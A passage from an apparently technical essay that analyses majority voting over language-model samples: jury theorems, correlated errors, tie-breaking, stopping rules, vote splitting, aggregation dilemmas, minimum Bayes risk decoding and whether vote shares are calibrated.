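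The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate and equally correlated, which is not true of real committees. Li and Hai also compared actual committees of 3 and 25 models. The 25-model committees did better on fact checking, code review and a test of common misconceptions. They did slightly worse at checking mathematical solutions, a task on which many of the smaller models performed close to chance.

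### What another sample is evidence of

Dietrich and List proposed a jury model that fits repeated sampling better than Condorcet's. In Condorcet's model, the state of the world influences each vote directly, as if each juror had witnessed the crime separately. In Dietrich and List's model, the state of the world produces a body of evidence and all the jurors vote on that same evidence, so their votes are independent given the evidence but not given the state of the world alone.

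If each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, a large jury almost always reaches the ideal interpretation. But the evidence may be misleading, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit. Depending on the standard of proof, even a unanimous verdict may not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large the jury.

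With a language model, the answer distribution takes the place of the shared evidence. Each additional sample helps estimate that distribution more precisely. It provides information about the world only to the extent that the model's answers depend on what is true, and once the distribution is known, further samples add nothing.

In Dietrich and List's theory, a large jury at least reads its evidence correctly, but a language model may misread its prompt in most of its samples, even when the prompt contains all the information it needs.

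### Confidence from a margin

Under Condorcet's assumptions, an observer can calculate how likely a majority is to be right from its margin alone. Suppose 14 independent jurors, each right with probability 0.7, split 8 to 6, and neither verdict was more likely beforehand. The probability of a split with eight right votes is proportional to $0.7^8 \times 0.3^6$, and the probability of one with eight wrong votes is proportional to $0.7^6 \times 0.3^8$. Most of the factors cancel. For a margin of $d$ votes, the general result is

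$$\Pr(\text{majority is right} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and a margin of $d = 2$, the formula gives 0.845, the value Sasahara and colleagues report for the 8 to 6 split. A vote of 2 to 0 would give the same confidence, because the formula does not depend on the total number of votes.

The formula is correct if $p$ is the model's success rate on the question being asked. In practice a developer knows only an average over many questions, which can be badly misleading. The table compares the formula's result for $p = 0.7$ with the correct confidence for the earlier example, in which the model is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest.

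| Vote | Formula with $p = 0.7$ | Correct confidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 8 to 6 | 0.845 | 0.744 |
| 9 to 5 | 0.967 | 0.750 |
| 14 to 0 | 0.99999 | 0.750 |

The first sample raises confidence in its answer from 0.5 to 0.7. All later samples together can raise it only to 0.75, because the model's samples tend to be unanimous on questions it gets wrong as well as on those it gets right.

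The votes on a single question are not enough to detect this problem. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the pattern of splits is the same whether each sample is right with probability 0.7 or 0.3. An 8 to 6 split is equally common in both cases, but when the probability is 0.3, the majority in that split is right only 15.5% of the time.

A developer can better estimate how reliable a majority is by collecting questions with known answers and counting how often majorities of a given size are right. Kohli's judges agreed unanimously on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The count is useful only if the test questions resemble the ones the system will answer.

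### Do mixed models or varied prompts restore independence?

A program could try to reduce shared errors by sampling answers from different models, or from one model given different wordings of the question, because their mistakes might differ.

Mixing models helps to some extent. In Li and Hai's data, different models had a latent correlation of about 0.6, compared with a median of 1.00 for one model sampled repeatedly. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams of up to 30 agents in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Of the changes they tested, only mixing models lowered the correlation enough to raise the ceiling on effective team size. Letting copies of one model read each other's answers had the opposite effect. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, 30 such agents produced the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers, compared with about 6 when they revised their work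 without seeing the others' answers. But more varied answers are not always more accurate, and the ceiling remained when Bertalanič and Fortuna measured which agents were right instead of what they answered.

Choosing models from different developers does not guarantee different errors. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven developers was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the 2.09 expected from seven judges with the full panel's average correlation. Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs after adjusting for ability and task.

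Kohli attributes the seven-judge result to the best judges making their errors on the same hard items. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue more generally that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. A developer can make a panel more varied by adding weaker models, but their votes may outweigh the best model's. On a second set of sentence pairs, Kohli's panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%, although a developer needs questions with known answers to identify the best member. On the first set, removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy. Weighting the judges by their past accuracy hardly helped.

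Asking models to reason has had mixed effects on the correlation between them. It raised the average correlation in Kohli's panel from 0.39 to 0.46. In Li and Hai's data, it lowered the estimated correlation among 11 open-weight models on all four tasks, though the mathematics result was also consistent with no change. They found no clear effect among the leading commercial models.

There is less evidence on varied prompts. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature to 0.5, and each time the panel of nine judges was worth between 2.15 and 2.17 independent votes. None of these changes made the judges independent. But all nine judges received the same version in each test, so the results don't show what would happen if one vote combined answers to several wordings.

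A vote that pools samples equally from several prompt wordings would converge to the most common answer in the average of their answer distributions. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time under each of two wordings. Under the first, it gives wrong answer A 50% of the time and wrong answer B 10% of the time, and under the second, it gives A 10% of the time and B 50% of the time. A large vote using either wording alone returns a wrong answer. If the samples are split equally between the wordings, A and B each get 30% of the votes and the correct answer wins with 40%. If both wordings favor the same wrong answer, the combined vote still returns it. Bay and Yearick described a test of whether more varied prompts and different sampling settings raise the limit on accuracy, but they left the experiment for later work.

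## How do ties, wording and the choice of ballot change the result?

The result of a vote depends on both the model's answers and the code that calls the model and counts its outputs. This code determines how to break ties, when to stop sampling, which outputs count as the same answer, and what the samples vote on. Two programs that differ in these choices can take different actions even if they use the same model.

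### Breaking a tie

*Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) reports ties in 4% to 5% of votes, and somewhat fewer when each sample ranks several answers instead of naming one. Ties are much more common on close questions. If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question half the time, ten samples tie in about a quarter of votes, and 40 samples tie in about an eighth.

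Some programs break ties by a fixed order, which is reproducible but favors the same answers every time. ProFees, a medical billing system from Oracle Health, runs a model three times to rate the complexity of a patient's visit and breaks ties by taking the first rating in sorted order, according to *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Three runs that gave levels 2, 3 and 4 would produce level 2. A developer might want this bias because billing too high carries legal risk, although billing too low loses revenue. When four votes are cast on a yes-or-no decision, always breaking ties toward no means that yes needs three votes to win.

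Other programs return whichever tied answer appeared first. If all the samples come from the same distribution, this is equivalent to a fair coin toss, because every ordering of the same votes is equally likely. But if the program samples in parallel and records answers as they arrive, it favors answers with short reasoning, which tend to finish first.

Breaking ties at random favors no answer, but the same tally can then lead to different actions on different runs. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), which combines forecasts from groups of models, avoids this in its evaluation by averaging the score over all tied answers, but a deployed program has to pick one. The tie-breaking rule may barely affect average benchmark results. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which used 50 samples per question, switching from lowest-label to random tie-breaking changed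 the main statistic by at most 0.009.

The program can also break a tie by drawing more samples. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computes a file's digital fingerprint through a long chain of arithmetic operations. The program samples each operation three times and starts another round if the answers tie. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) cautions that unlimited extra queries may be impractical and considers a random choice only slightly worse. Using the model's confidence to break ties probably adds little, since Wang and colleagues and Althoubi both found that confidence signals hardly improve on a plain count.

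Finally, the program can abstain. *SLMJury* (2026) has three models judge whether a solution is correct and returns "undefined" if no verdict gets two votes. When the vote is on an action rather than a question, abstaining usually leaves things as they are, which may be the worst option. For example, if an agent abstains on whether to close a leaking valve, the valve stays open.

A tie shows only that the model recommended both actions equally often, not that they are equally good. One of them may have much worse consequences if it is wrong. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. A 20 to 20 split among the samples would not change those values, so the walker should still take the umbrella.

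### Why an even number of votes adds nothing

With two possible answers and ties broken by a fair coin toss, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. Liu proves this by deleting one of $2n$ votes at random. If either answer led, it led by at least two votes, so it still wins with the remaining $2n-1$. If the vote was tied, each answer is equally likely to lose a vote, so the deletion breaks the tie just as a coin toss would.

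If each sample is right with probability 0.8, for example, the majority of three votes is right 89.6% of the time. Four votes produce a correct majority 81.9% of the time and a tie 15.4% of the time. Half of those ties are resolved correctly, so the total is again 89.6%.

The extra vote is useful if the program abstains on ties. With two samples from this model, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. A program that answers only when the two agree abstains 32% of the time and is right in 94% of the cases it answers.

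The equality can also fail with three or more possible answers. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.4 and two wrong answers have 0.3 each. Voting is right 42.4% of the time with three votes and 43.8% with four. Deleting one vote from a 2-1-1 result can turn a clear win into a three-way tie.

### Close votes

A vote can be unreliable without being tied. Suppose the mode has probability 0.40, the runner-up has 0.35, and the rest is scattered over rare answers. The mode's lead after $m$ samples averages $0.05m$ votes, with a standard deviation of about $0.86\sqrt{m}$. For the mode to lead with 95% probability, the average lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

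$$m \approx \frac{1.645^2\,(p_1 + p_2 - \Delta^2)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2.706 \times 0.7475}{0.0025} \approx 809$$

where $\Delta = p_1 - p_2$. Most programs use far fewer samples. The table shows how often the mode wins, with random tie-breaking, and how often two separate votes on the same prompt return different answers.

| Samples | Mode wins | Two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
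| 40 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 800 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

When the runner-up's probability is 0.35, rerunning a vote with 40 samples, the number Wang and colleagues used, changes the answer almost half the time. If the runner-up's probability were 0.20, about 38 samples would give the most likely answer a 95% chance of winning.

### Sampling until the leader is clear

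A program that always draws 800 samples wastes most of them on questions where the model nearly always gives the same answer. It can save samples by stopping once one answer is far enough ahead. When only two answers matter, the lead it should wait for is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log\left((1-\delta)/\delta\right)}{\log(p_1/p_2)} \right\rceil$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of returning the wrong leader. For shares of 0.40 and 0.35 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the required lead is 23 votes. Reaching it takes about 420 samples on average, roughly half as many as a vote of fixed size needs.

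The formula requires the probabilities, which a program rarely knows. The method in *Best-of-∞* estimates them during sampling. After each sample, it calculates the probability $P$ that the current leader is the true mode, allowing for answers that have not appeared yet. From this it computes a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the votes support the leader:

$$\mathrm{BF} \approx s \cdot \frac{P}{1-P}$$

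where $s$ is the number of different answers so far. Sampling stops when the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or the program reaches its maximum number of samples. Komiyama and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500. An average of 3 samples matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and an average of about 10 matched a fixed 100. The savings in tokens were smaller, because the method stops earliest on easy problems, which need less text per answer.

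Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, decide when to stop sampling using information from earlier questions about how concentrated the model's answers usually are. Their rule counts votes for the leader and the runner-up separately and groups all other answers together. If the answer probabilities are known, but not which answer has which probability, this grouping loses no efficiency in the limit of very high confidence. In a simulation with eight possible answers and a 95% target, the rule found the model's most likely answer 96.4% of the time, using 12.4 samples on average. An earlier rule without prior information found it 99.5% of the time but used 24.6 samples on average.

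Counting only the leader's votes can greatly increase the number of samples needed. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the top two probabilities are known in advance to be either 0.51 and 0.10 or 0.49 and 0.48. The leader gets about half the votes in both cases, so its count alone barely distinguishes a large lead from a negligible one. A program that has this information but ignores the runner-up may need over 80 times as many samples as one with no prior information.

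These rules are designed to find the most common answer, which may be wrong. On CommonsenseQA, with a 95% target, Huang and colleagues' rule stopped after one sample for two of three models, because repeated samples from those models rarely differed. Accuracy was less than a percentage point lower than with the earlier rule, which used about five samples. Stopping early occasionally helped, because it returned the second most common answer when that answer was correct.

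### The million-step task

MAKER, the system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, samples candidates for each move until one is three votes ahead. Meyerson and colleagues chose this lead by calculating how reliable each step had to be. If a sample gives the correct move with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong move, the correct move is the first to lead by $k$ votes with probability $p^k/(p^k + (1-p)^k)$. This is another form of the earlier formula for confidence from a margin.

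The whole task succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. For 1,048,575 steps, the formula gives the following chances of finishing without an error.

| Lead required | One error in 1,000 samples | One error in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | 35% | about 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

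The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why such small votes are enough.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard. Before the full run, two trials on the same 10,000 random steps had no errors in common, which suggested that mistakes were mostly random. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than equal difficulty would predict. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, which tended to come from confused reasoning. Nearly all steps took only a few rounds, though one took 18.

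The result shows how well voting can work when the correct move is the model's most likely answer at every step. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy in its prompt, so it only had to follow instructions. If the correct move had a probability of 0.4 on some step and a single wrong move had 0.6, requiring a three-vote lead would cut the chance of choosing correctly from 40% to 23%.

A lead of three is also weak evidence on its own that the model strongly favors an answer. If two answers are equally likely, one of them will still get three votes ahead, after nine samples on average. Because voting always stops at a lead of three, the number of samples it took is a better sign of how close the decision was.

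### Equivalent answers that split the vote

Suppose a web agent samples its next action ten times. Three samples click the search button, three press Enter in the search box, and four open the page of special offers. The first two actions have the same effect, so six of the ten samples would run the search. But if the program counts votes by the exact text of each action, opening the special offers page wins with four votes.

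Taking more samples makes vote splitting worse. Suppose two outputs that start a search each have a probability of 0.3, and a third that doesn't has a probability of 0.4. A single sample starts a search 60% of the time, but a very large vote almost never does, because the split makes the third output the most common answer. Splitting also means that the winner can depend on which losing options are available.

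Vote splitting may explain why voting hurt the agents in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026). At each step, a program sampled several candidate actions from the model gpt-oss-120b and chose the most common one. The table gives the share of tasks completed on two benchmarks.

| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
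| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that similar actions with different wordings split the vote on Online-Mind2Web, where tasks take more steps. This is uncertain because their program already used a language model to group equivalent actions before counting. Larger votes would also hurt if the most common action was wrong at important steps. The Online-Mind2Web figures come from a single run of 300 tasks, and another model judged success.

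Besides parsing answers or grouping them by meaning, programs can keep equivalent answers from splitting the vote in other ways. MAKER requires exact matches, which works because its prompt prescribes one format for every move. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) uses Universal Self-Consistency, which prompts a model to choose among the full responses, so the program doesn't need a separate count.

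Merging similar answers requires a judgment about which differences matter. Suppose three samples recommend a $20 refund, three recommend a $25 refund and four recommend no refund. If the program counts the two amounts as separate answers, no refund wins with four votes. Merging them makes a refund win by six votes to four, but leaves the amount undecided.

Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the count with an arbiter, a further call to the same model that takes the grouped actions and picks one. With five candidates per step, this raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, but on WebArena-Lite only from 42.4% to 42.8%. The arbiter helped most when the candidates disagreed and sometimes overruled a correct consensus, so their final system calls it only when the vote is close or scattered. Komiyama and colleagues found no such advantage for model judges on AIME 2025. With five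 answers per problem, voting scored 85.4% and the better of two model-judge methods scored 82.9%, though the margins of error overlap.

### Voting on reasons or on the action

Even without ties or ambiguous wording, the result can depend on which question the samples vote on. Suppose a program should delete an old database only if nobody uses it (P) and its backup is complete (Q). The program draws three samples.

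| Sample | Unused? (P) | Backup complete? (Q) | Delete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the program votes on the action, it keeps the database. If it votes separately on P and Q, the two conditions for deletion, and then applies the rule, it deletes the database. The results differ even though each sample is consistent, because most samples affirm P and most affirm Q, but fewer than half affirm both.

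Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, who may have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and show that it can affect any group that votes on connected questions. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition still has a two-thirds majority, so voting on the conditions would approve the sacrifice.

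Taking more samples does not remove the dilemma. If a model produces each of the three patterns in the database example a third of the time, P and Q will each still get two-thirds of a very large vote, and deletion will get one-third.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts every combination of rational individual judgments, treats all voters alike, and decides every proposition by the same function of the votes on it. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows a similar problem when numerical estimates are combined by taking their average or median. If one sample predicts 10 sales at $10 and another predicts 5 sales at $20, both imply revenue of $100, but the average number of sales multiplied by the average price is $112.50.

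Which ballot is more accurate depends on the facts of the case. Suppose each sample judges P and Q independently and is right about each 70% of the time. The table gives the probability of deletion under each method.

| Facts | One sample | Three votes on P and Q | Three votes on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q both true | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Only one true | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Neither true | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

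Voting on the conditions makes the program more likely to delete in all three cases, so it increases both correct and mistaken deletions. The choice of method therefore depends partly on whether a mistaken deletion is more harmful than a failure to delete. With very many samples, voting on the conditions would almost always be right in this example, while voting on deletion would almost always be wrong when both conditions hold, because only 49% of samples would then recommend it.

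ProFees votes separately on the complexity of the patient's problems, the data reviewed and the risk involved, then assigns the highest level that at least two of these three elements reach. Suppose the first run rates problems and data as moderate and risk as low, the second rates problems and risk as moderate and data as low, and the third rates everything low. Two of the three runs would give the visit a moderate level overall, so a vote on the overall level would choose moderate. But only the problems element gets a moderate rating from a majority of runs, so ProFees would assign a low level. One advantage is that the ratings it reports always support the final code, which matters to auditors.

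### Voting at each step or on whole plans

An agent that votes at every step can run into the discursive dilemma over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defense spending. When it considers cuts to other spending in September, its earlier decisions constrain the answer. An agent might vote on whether the database is unused, add the result to its prompt, then vote on the backup and add that result too. By the time it votes on deletion, the prompt presents both conditions as facts, and nearly every sample will recommend deleting. Recording how close each vote was would at least keep that uncertainty in the prompt.

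Step-by-step voting can also choose a different plan even when all the reasoning is consistent. Suppose a model is asked how to handle a faulty software release and proposes these plans.

| Plan | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Restore the previous version | 40% |
| Write a fix, then release it immediately | 30% |
| Write a fix, then test it first | 30% |

Restoring the previous version wins a vote on whole plans, but writing a fix wins a vote on the first step, by 60% to 40%. If the model's preferences stay the same after that step, the next vote, on whether to test the fix before releasing it, is a tie.

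Neither method is always better. Voting on whole plans splits the support for writing a fix, while voting by steps commits the agent to a fix before choosing how to release it. For long tasks, whole-plan voting becomes impractical. A sample that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 1,000-step plan correctly only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a program would have to draw tens of thousands of plans before two correct ones were likely to match.

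## Is the vote a form of expected utility maximization?

The vote picks the answer with the highest expected utility if an answer has value only when it is right and each answer's share of the samples equals the probability that it is right. The first condition holds for most exam questions. The second is often false, but the vote can still pick the best answer in those cases.

### The derivation

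Suppose a program must return one answer to a question that has exactly one correct answer. The states are then the possible correct answers. Let $P(y)$ be the credence that $y$ is correct, and let the utility of returning $a$ be 1 if $a = y$ and 0 otherwise. This is all-or-nothing utility, which statisticians usually express as a penalty called 0-1 loss. The expected utility formula becomes

$$EU(a) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\mathbb{1}(a = y) = P(a)$$

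Every term in the sum is zero except the one where $y = a$, so the expected utility of an answer is the probability that it is right, and the most probable answer has the highest expected utility.

We can apply this argument to a language model by using its answer distribution as the credences. Suppose a model answers the question about Henry's bike trip with 25 in 60% of samples, 40 in 30% and 35 in 10%. If these shares are also the probabilities that each answer is right, then returning 25 has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for 40 and 0.1 for 35. The answer with the highest expected utility is the mode, and the vote will return it if the program draws enough samples.

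### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding is a general method for choosing among a model's outputs by expected utility. The program returns the output with the lowest expected error, or risk, which may not be the most probable output. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that self-consistency is a special case of this method. Written in terms of gains instead of errors, their general formula is

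$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in H} \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{y \in E} G(y, a)$$

Here $E$ is the evidence set, the samples that represent what the right output might be. $H$ is the hypothesis set, the outputs the program chooses from. $G(y, a)$ is the gain from returning $a$ if $y$ is right. Many systems use the same samples for both sets.

If the gain is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the sum counts the samples that equal $a$, and the formula becomes the vote. Only the final answers have to match. If the program compared whole texts, including the reasoning, it would select the most probable text, which might not end in the most probable answer. Suppose one text with a probability of 0.05 ends in 40, while 600 other texts, each with a probability of 0.001, end in 25. The most probable text then ends in 40, even though 25 is the most probable answer, with a total probability of 0.6.

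Bertsch and colleagues use this framework to explain an early finding by Wang and colleagues that voting works better over random samples than over the outputs of beam search, a procedure that keeps only the most probable texts. With ten outputs per question, the model UL2-20B scored 25.3% on the AQuA math questions with voting over samples and 21.2% with voting over beam search outputs. Under this framework, the difference arises because random samples, unlike beam search outputs, give an unbiased estimate of the answer distribution.

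*Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same equivalence and adds a separate reward model that scores each solution. In the simplest version, each vote counts in proportion to its solution's score. If three samples answer 40 with scores of 0.2 and two answer 25 with scores of 0.9, then 25 wins by 1.8 to 0.6. In effect, the weights replace the model's answer distribution with a different set of credences. The utility stays the same, since a right answer is still worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

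### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that all errors are equally bad, and this can be stated exactly. Let $r_y$ be the utility of the right answer when $y$ is correct, and $w_y$ the utility of any wrong answer in the same case. Then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,w_y + P(a)\,(r_a - w_a)$$

The sum is the same whichever answer the program returns, so only the last term matters. The most probable answer is sure to be the best only if the difference $r_a - w_a$ is the same for every answer. If missing a tumor is worse than raising a false alarm, for example, the difference varies, and the most probable diagnosis may not be the best to act on.

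The derivation also assumes that each answer's share of the samples equals the credence one should have in it. With all-or-nothing utility, it is enough that the most common answer is also the most likely to be correct. For example, if three answers have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but are correct with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the vote still returns the best answer.

Finally, the options must be answers to a question of fact. The derivation uses the same list for the options and the states, so an answer can equal the truth. "Take the umbrella" is an action, so it can't equal a state of the weather. A developer could restore the match by asking which action will turn out best and treating each possible reply as a state. All-or-nothing utility would then give full value to picking the better action, however small its advantage, which belongs to a different theory of choice.

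### Other utilities select other answers

Suppose seven samples estimate a quantity as 2, 2, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and each sample is equally likely to be right. The vote returns 2. If the penalty is the distance from the truth, the best answer is the median, 5. If the penalty is the square of that distance, the best answer is the mean, about 4.7.

| Answer returned | Chance of an exact match | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
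|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (mode) | 0.43 | 2.71 | 14.14 |
| 5 (median) | 0.14 | 2.29 | 6.86 |
| 4.71 (mean) | 0 | 2.33 | 6.78 |

The median minimizes absolute error because raising an estimate slightly moves it closer to every sample above it and further from every sample below it. The total distance stops falling when as many samples lie below the estimate as above it. Squared error gives more weight to distant samples, and its minimum is the mean, where the deviations above and below cancel out.

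The hypothesis set matters too. If the program may return only answers that appeared among the samples, minimizing squared error also selects 5. If any estimate within 2 of the truth is good enough, the best answer is 4, even though no sample gave it, because five of the seven samples lie within 2 of it.

Exact match is of little use in translation because two good translations of a sentence rarely have the same wording. Bertsch and colleagues describe systems that instead use measures of similarity, such as the number of shared phrases. Choosing outputs by one measure generally improves scores on that measure the most, but the outputs also inherit its flaws. For instance, choosing by BLEU, a common phrase-matching score, leads to shorter sentences.

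### Temperature changes the shares without new evidence

A credence should depend on the evidence, but vote shares also change with the temperature setting, which carries no information about the question. In the earlier example with two candidate tokens, the leading token's probability was 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.62 at a temperature of 2. If those tokens were the possible answers to a question, at most one of these probabilities could be the right credence.

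The same token leads at both temperatures, so a large vote would return it at either one. But when a model reasons before answering, the temperature can change the winner. At temperatures near zero, almost every sample repeats the greedy answer, which for PaLM-540B on the bike question was 40, and wrong. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that raising the temperature makes single samples less accurate but very large votes more accurate, often up to a temperature of about 1. With few samples, lower temperatures work better.

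Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured how temperature affects vote shares on 296 questions about future events. A small forecasting model answered each question ten times at each of ten temperatures, with the same background material in the prompt. As the temperature rose, the average share of the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but the accuracy of individual answers stayed near 37% until the temperature passed about 1.6. If a program had used these shares as credences, its credence in the most common answer would have fallen by about half without good reason.

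The vote can also change with the order of the options on a multiple-choice test, though that order is not evidence about the right answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gave GPT-4.1 mini 48 science questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, drawing 50 samples each time. The vote was right 50% of the time in the original order and 29% after shuffling, although the test is small and the margins of error overlap. The same answer won in all three orders on only 35% of the questions.

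### Are vote shares calibrated?

Vote shares could still be reasonable credences at normal settings if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often answers are right. For example, among questions where the winner has 70% of the votes, it should be right 70% of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) uses a stricter definition that also covers the losing answers. If four options have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, they must be right 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time across all questions with that split. A program that minimizes squared error needs this stricter calibration because it uses every share.

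Wang and colleagues found that their model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions, and took this as a sign that it was poorly calibrated. But those were probabilities of individual texts, so they don't show whether vote shares, which combine many texts, are calibrated.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested vote shares directly in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, sampling 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were almost always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even if they had under a billion parameters.

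Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from how base models are trained. A model scores better when it gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. If it gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers would improve its score. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They conjecture that training finds such improvements if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. A model can plausibly do this for a question about the capital of France, but not for a problem that takes a page of working.

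The experiments fit this account. When base models reasoned step by step on math problems, their vote shares were too low. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often won with a weak plurality. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident instead. One family of models based on Mistral-7B remained calibrated after training on example answers but became poorly calibrated after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the preferred answer in pairs of answers.

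Ding's main data show how large the overconfidence can be. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. The table gives results on GPQA Diamond. Ding computed the calibration error by grouping the votes by the winner's share, then averaging the gap between share and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size.

| Model | Winner's average share | Winner right | Calibration error | Winner wrong when its share is at least 80% |
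|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models and the worst calibrated. The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. When Ding repeated part of the test with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini, but both were right on 48% of questions. A small check on Claude models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7's winning answers had an average vote share of 0.94 but were right 58% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate and better calibrated.

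Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They compared four measures of confidence on 685,000 responses from up to 20 models, and only agreement between samples was well calibrated. Part of the disagreement with Ding probably comes from their study design. On multiple-choice tests, they had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. Three of four options are wrong, so a model that consistently rejected everything would be right 75% of the time. Their main summary statistic is also a correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even if every share is 20 points too high.

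Findings on reasoning also conflict. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning spoils the calibration of base models on mathematics. But *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, reports that reasoning improved the calibration of vote shares in all 16 comparisons. Some calibration errors remained large, such as Gemma3-4B's on one difficult benchmark, which fell from 0.75 to 0.54.

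Both results make sense if reasoning raises accuracy more than agreement. A model whose shares were already calibrated then becomes underconfident, while an overconfident model moves closer to calibration. Ding's two rows for GPT-4.1 mini fit this pattern, because reasoning raised the winner's accuracy by six points and left its average share almost unchanged. But reasoning doesn't make agreement safe to trust. When Althoubi turned on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, the chance that two wrong answers to the same GPQA question matched rose from 65% to 77%.

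Overall, the vote shares are better at ranking answers than at measuring how likely they are to be right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly cautions that a vote share is not a probability of correctness, but finds that the two rise together across 36 pairings of model and dataset.

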